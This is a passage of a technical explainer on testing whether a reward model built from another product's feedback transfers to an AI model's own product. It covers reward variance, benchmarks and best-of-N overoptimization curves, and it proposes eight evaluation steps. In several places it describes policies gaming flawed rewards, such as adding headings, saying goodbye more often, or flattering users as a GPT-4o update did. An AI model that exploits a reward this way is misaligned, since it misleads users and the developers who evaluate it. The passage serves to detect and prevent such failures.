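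An accurate reward model can also teach too slowly. A policy learns from differences between the scores of responses it is likely to write. If a correct git answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one 0.50, the ranking is right but the policy has little incentive to change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

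V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the reward scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

They tested this with a small language model, treating an existing reward model as the ground truth. The table shows three of the six reward models they compared.

| Reward model | Variance V | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
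|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the six reward models, the true gain after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with V and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because there were only six models and the team included the perfect but compressed one to show that a perfect ranking can improve a policy slowly. The second row is more relevant to transfer. A developer who tested that reward model only on responses like its training data would have seen 76% accuracy, but it was right only 59% of the time on the responses it had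 to score during policy training.

Developers can measure V without any labels by scoring several responses to each prompt. They must first put the scores on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. A high V is not enough, since the reward model can still rank the responses wrongly.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response. This is consistent with the example of the worthless response, because their guarantee requires the response to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. They also show that underrating a mediocre response can help, since the policy might otherwise settle on it and be slow to find a better one. They built versions of accuracy that weight each error by how much it harms training. These usually predicted the trained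 policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Do reward benchmarks predict trained models?

Public benchmarks test reward models on responses from many sources, so a developer might hope that a good benchmark score predicts a good policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained nine versions of it with direct preference optimization. They entered these versions in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

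The best version had an expected win rate of about 55% of votes against the untrained model. Four of the nine versions scored slightly below the untrained model, though the differences were within the margin of error. All nine reward models were popular or high-ranking at the time, so a good reputation did not guarantee improvement.

The team then looked for measurements that would have predicted these results. Accuracy on individual pairs of chat responses predicted them best, and the team's benchmark, PPE, reached a correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many measurements, which tends to inflate the correlation of the best one. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy,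 perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness.

Benchmarks are better at predicting how well reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests.

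The relationship was much weaker for policies trained with reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. Reward models that suited the training setup all produced policies of about the same quality, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different language model from the policy's, or was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. The difference in prompts is especially relevant to reused feedback, because a reward model from another product has nearly always been trained on different prompts.

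Results are similar for more specialized benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 for a test based on Chatbot Arena. For counseling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation with best-of-N results of 0.70 for its benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. This gap is too small to show that the specialized test is better, and *PRMB* scored the best-of-N results by their similarity to counselors' replies, which is a crude measure of good counseling.

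Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of these models' choices only weakly predicted how well the trained policies performed. A score that also checked the models' reasons correlated at 0.95 with policy performance on one dataset. A reward model that picks the right answer to a git question because that answer has more headings may pick the wrong answer to the next question.

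Benchmarks can therefore help a developer discard poor reward models, but they don't distinguish well among decent ones or test the developer's own product. The eight steps below are a proposal for testing that product, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. Some steps have more support than others.

### 1. Write down why the signal should reflect quality

Forum votes might be expected to transfer because programmers upvote git answers that work, a reward model can recognize such answers from the text, and people who use the assistant want the same kind of answer. Any of these claims could be false, and each gives us something to measure.

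The developer should then list other reasons for the same label and consider how a policy would exploit each one. At Meta, a developer who had listed "users also leave a heart when they sign off" could have predicted that the policy would say goodbye more often and counted farewells before and after training.

This test takes almost no effort, but it only covers explanations that someone thinks of. People who have handled the source product's feedback, such as forum moderators or support agents, may know reasons for a label that the developer would miss.

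### 2. Collect preference pairs in the target interface

The developer next needs a few hundred comparisons from target users. As these users make their own requests, the assistant occasionally shows them two responses and asks which they prefer. Both responses should come from the policy the developer plans to train, because the reward model will have to rank that policy's responses.

Suppose the reward model agrees with users on 62% of 500 pairs. The margin of error is

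1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) = 0.043

or about 4 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 58% and 66%. This is clearly better than guessing. To judge whether it is good, the developer asks other users to judge some of the same pairs. If they agree with the original user 70% of the time, this human ceiling gives

(62 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 60%

The reward model has recovered 60% of the achievable gain over chance, but this estimate is imprecise. If the ceiling comes from 200 pairs, it has its own margin of error of about 6 points, and the combined 95% interval for the 60% runs from roughly 30% to 90%.

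The 70% is not a strict limit either. Suppose that for every pair, 82% of users prefer one response and 18% the other. Two randomly chosen users will agree only 70% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority. But a reward model that always picks the majority's choice will be right 82% of the time. If the limit is 82%, an accuracy of 62% achieves only 38% of the possible gain. Having several people judge each pair brings the estimate closer to the true limit. In this example, the majority of three people would agree with the original user 76% of the time.

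The developer should also show some users the same pair twice, some time apart, with the order of the responses reversed. If people often contradict themselves, the two responses are similar in quality or the question is unclear. If each person is consistent but people disagree with each other, they want different things, so no single score can fit all their preferences.

These comparisons measure ranking transfer only for users who agree to answer and can judge what they see. Someone comparing two git commands may not know that one deletes unsaved work. When mistakes are hard to see, the developer needs experts or a program that runs the command.

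### 3. Measure accuracy separately for different kinds of response

An overall accuracy of 62% could hide a reward model that is right 66% of the time on ordinary answers and 20% of the time on refusals. The developer should check at least these groups:

- pairs in which one response refuses the request
- pairs in which one response corrects a mistake by the user
- pairs in which the better response is much shorter
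- pairs in which one response asks a question instead of answering

Refusals and corrections need particular attention because users may react badly to them even when the model is right, as with the complaints about justified refusals in WildChat.

A random sample will contain too few pairs from less common groups, such as pairs that include a refusal. If 8% of the 500 pairs include a refusal, the accuracy measured on those 40 pairs has a margin of error of about 15 points. The developer should collect about 200 pairs for each important group, which reduces the margin to about 7 points, and then weight the groups by how common they are to calculate overall accuracy.

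With ten groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one true accuracy will lie outside its 95% interval, so a surprising result should be checked on a second sample. The developer should take a confirmed weakness seriously even if the average is good, given what Frick and colleagues found about the weakest categories. For refusals and corrections where users have an interest in the wrong answer, the label should come from the developer's policy or an expert. These checks can't reveal a failure in a group that nobody has defined, or a flaw too rare to appear in the sample.

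### 4. Show identical responses in both interfaces

If the reward model does badly, the developer needs to know whether target users have different preferences or the source product recorded its users' preferences inaccurately. The developer can investigate this by showing the same pairs in both products, asking both groups the same question, and also collecting each product's ordinary feedback.

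The table gives invented results for 200 pairs of git answers, each with a long and a short version.

| Share of pairs in which the long answer did better | Forum | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| When people chose the answer they would rather receive | 60% | 58% |
| In the product's ordinary feedback | 75% | 45% |

The two groups gave almost the same answers when asked directly, so this looks like feedback shift. Perhaps forum voters reward visible effort, while assistant users give a thumbs-up as soon as they have a working command. If assistant users had chosen the long answer only 35% of the time when asked, that would suggest a preference shift, which cleaning up the votes would not solve.

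A difference between the groups could also arise because the two products have different users. To check this, the developer can recruit one set of participants and randomly assign each person to the forum layout or the chat window. If choices differ between the products' own users but not between the randomly assigned groups, the difference is probably due to the users rather than the interface.

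The weakness of this test is that participants know someone is asking for their preference. They may choose the answer that seems more thorough, even though they would have wanted the short one in the middle of their own work. A forum layout with two answers and no vote totals also omits some of what influences real voters.

### 5. Change the format and keep the content

A program or a language model can rewrite each response without changing its meaning, for example by turning a list into a paragraph or removing the headings. The developer then counts how often the reward model's ranking of two responses flips. The developer can use the meaning-preserving changes in reWordBench, but the most useful rewrites match the target interface's format, such as plain text for a voice assistant or a narrow column for a phone.

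The size of the change in score matters too. Suppose the better of two git answers usually scores 0.5 higher than the worse one, and adding headings to any answer raises its score by 0.4. The reward model would still rank most pairs correctly, but a policy could gain most of that 0.5 by adding headings instead of improving the answer.

A change in score may be correct, because users may prefer a list to a dense paragraph. The developer should therefore show a sample of the original and rewritten responses to target users. If users choose the version with headings 52% of the time and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 60% from a score gap of 0.4, the reward model overvalues headings. Someone also needs to check that the rewriting preserved the content, since removing a list can easily remove a warning with it.

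This test finds cues that the developer thought to change. It won't find a preference for flattery or false confidence, since removing those changes what the response says.

### 6. Select from more and more responses

The tests so far have used ordinary responses. To test the reward model under optimization, the developer can run best-of-N sampling with N at 1, 4, 16 and 64, and have target users compare the selected responses with ordinary ones. The users must make new judgments, because the reward model's score will keep rising with N whether or not the responses improve.

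The distance from the original policy, in nats (the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms), is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64, this is log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats. Doubling N at this point adds only about 0.7 nats, so applying more pressure through sampling soon takes a lot of compute.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, described how the true reward changes with this distance. Human judgments at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled the training data for smaller reward models, which they then optimized against. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

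best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In both curves, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. The table shows the best-of-N curve for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| N | KL in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.51 |
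| 256 | 4.55 | 0.31 |

With this reward model, selecting from 64 responses gives worse results than selecting from 4. A developer who tested only N = 4 and N = 64 might conclude that optimization made little difference and miss the peak between them.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N sampling does, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. The distance at which one method peaks is therefore not the right limit for the other. In their setup, a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given distance. A penalty can still help just by keeping the policy from going too far, so this result is compatible with the benefit that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan measured.

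*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these 2022 curves. It reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid over-optimization.

The original work had no clear formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

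σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p describes how often the responses in those comparisons are relevant to a new prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter one. A formula of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

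Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 7,000 comparisons to 15 million raises the limit by only about a third. The formula also suggests letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but developers don't know p for their own product, so they can't use it to calculate a specific budget. The formula also assumes that the labels come from the true reward, possibly with random noise. If 15 million forum votes measure something that assistant users don't want, the extra data will make the policy reach the wrong goal more reliably.

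Best-of-N results can be noisy because they depend on a single response per prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, found that judging the second-best response instead of the best gave noticeably different curves. Their alternative, RETA, averages over a larger group:

RETA(η) = average quality of the top η share by reward score / average quality of all responses

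If the average git answer is worth 6 out of 10 and the quarter with the highest reward scores averages 6.6, RETA(1/4) is 1.10. A reward model that chose at random would score 1.

Researchers drew 256 responses to each of 100 prompts and had GPT-4 rate them, which cost about $200. Developers can reuse those ratings for any number of reward models. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy measured on held-out human preferences.

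| Reward model | Accuracy | RETA(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 1.036 |
| RMv1-7B | 75.0% | 1.057 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 1.061 |
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 1.063 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 1.032 |
| GPT-4's own ratings | – | 1.184 |

RAFT-3B was by far the most accurate but had the second-lowest RETA of the ten models tested. Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included the test questions. Even Starling-7B achieved only about a third of the gain that perfect selection would have given. For some reward models, quality fell when the researchers looked at a smaller top share, a warning sign of over-optimization.

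For a transfer test, target users should judge the answers in place of GPT-4. Even then, the average over the top quarter can hide a flaw that affects only the highest scores, so developers also need to check smaller shares, although those estimates are noisier. RETA is a ratio, so it also depends on where the rating scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same git answers would average 5 and 5.6, and RETA would be 1.12. Chen and colleagues did not test whether RETA predicts the quality of trained policies.

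Someone should also read the selected responses and compare them with ordinary ones. Before Meta's assistant was trained on hearts, 0.72% of its responses contained "bye". If that chance were the same for every prompt, 37% of sets of 64 responses would have contained at least one such response, so a strong preference for farewells should have been visible. But a habit that appears in one response in 10,000 would turn up in only 0.6% of the sets. Because best-of-N sampling can only choose among responses the policy already writes, it can miss a rare habit that reinforcement learning could make common and then exaggerate.

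### 7. Check the reward against past releases

A company with an existing assistant knows how users received its earlier versions. It can score those versions' responses with the new reward model and check whether the versions users liked better get higher scores. This takes little effort because the user results already exist.

Backtests are also easy to overrate. Meta's heart model passed one, yet a policy trained on it still learned to say goodbye. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, how well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models was almost useless for predicting the policy it would produce. A reward model can learn to recognize the general style of a strong assistant without being able to tell a good response from a bad one by the same assistant.

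Releases that went wrong are the most informative. If the company once shipped a version that flattered users or refused too much, the reward model should score it below the previous version. The company should not judge releases by the same kind of user reaction that the reward was based on, as OpenAI partly did in its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The reward model also must not be trained on feedback about the releases it ranks.

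Failing a backtest is good evidence against a reward, but passing one is weaker evidence for it, because the new policy may exploit a flaw that no earlier version was rewarded for finding.

### 8. Train briefly, with limits set beforehand

Only training can test optimization transfer directly. A developer can usually do a short run with a small policy, but must compare the result with runs that use other rewards or prompts, because reinforcement learning can improve a policy even with a poor reward.

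Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, show how to set up such a comparison. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same method on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying only the type of prompt and the reward. The reward came either from a program or model that checked the final answer, or from a reward model that scored the whole response. AlpacaEval measures the quality of open-ended answers.

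| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer checker | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

On mathematics prompts, switching from the answer checker to the reward model added only 4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model and switching to chat prompts added another 27. Someone who compared only the first and last setups would see a 31-point gap and might credit the reward. The reward model was useful mainly where the prompts left room for better and worse ways to answer. The mathematics scores barely differed, so a developer who looked only at those would have concluded that neither the reward nor the prompts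 mattered.

An answer checker can't score chat requests that have no reference answer, which leaves one unavoidable gap in the design. No users took part, and the judges were language models. A second judge gave much lower scores but in the same order, so the exact sizes of the differences aren't reliable.

To test reused feedback, the developer could train four small policies, one for each combination of prompts (source or target) and reward model (trained on source or target feedback). If the source-trained reward model works only on source prompts, prompt shift is the likely cause. If it does worse than the target-trained one on both sets of prompts, the problem may be the labels. Each run took about three hours on eight GPUs in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, so the human judgments may well cost more than the training. However, results from a small policy are only a rough guide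 to a large one, since Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model varied from one policy to another.

Before the run starts, the developer should write down when it will stop. Otherwise, a rising reward score makes it tempting to continue. For example, the rules could be to stop if

- the KL divergence reaches the distance at which best-of-N responses stopped improving
- users' preference for the new policy over the original falls between two checks by more than the margin of error
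- accuracy on refusals or corrections drops by more than 5 points
- a suspicious habit, such as saying goodbye, becomes twice as common

The KL limit is probably cautious, because reinforcement learning tends to over-optimize at greater KL distances than best-of-N sampling does. The limit on users' preferences requires enough judgments to detect a real change. If users truly prefer the new policy 55% of the time, the developer needs about 800 comparisons, ignoring ties, for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Five independent checks at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time, so the developer should use a stricter threshold or confirm a bad result with a new sample.

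Users should make these comparisons in the target interface, on requests not used in training. Where possible, the developer should also ask them again days later, in case they regret acting on a response.

A short run may end before the policy finds a flaw in the reward. In the counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the policy improved before it got worse, so a run that stopped near the peak would have looked like a success. The same limits and fresh judgments therefore need to continue during full training, when the policy has more time to find flaws that the earlier tests missed.
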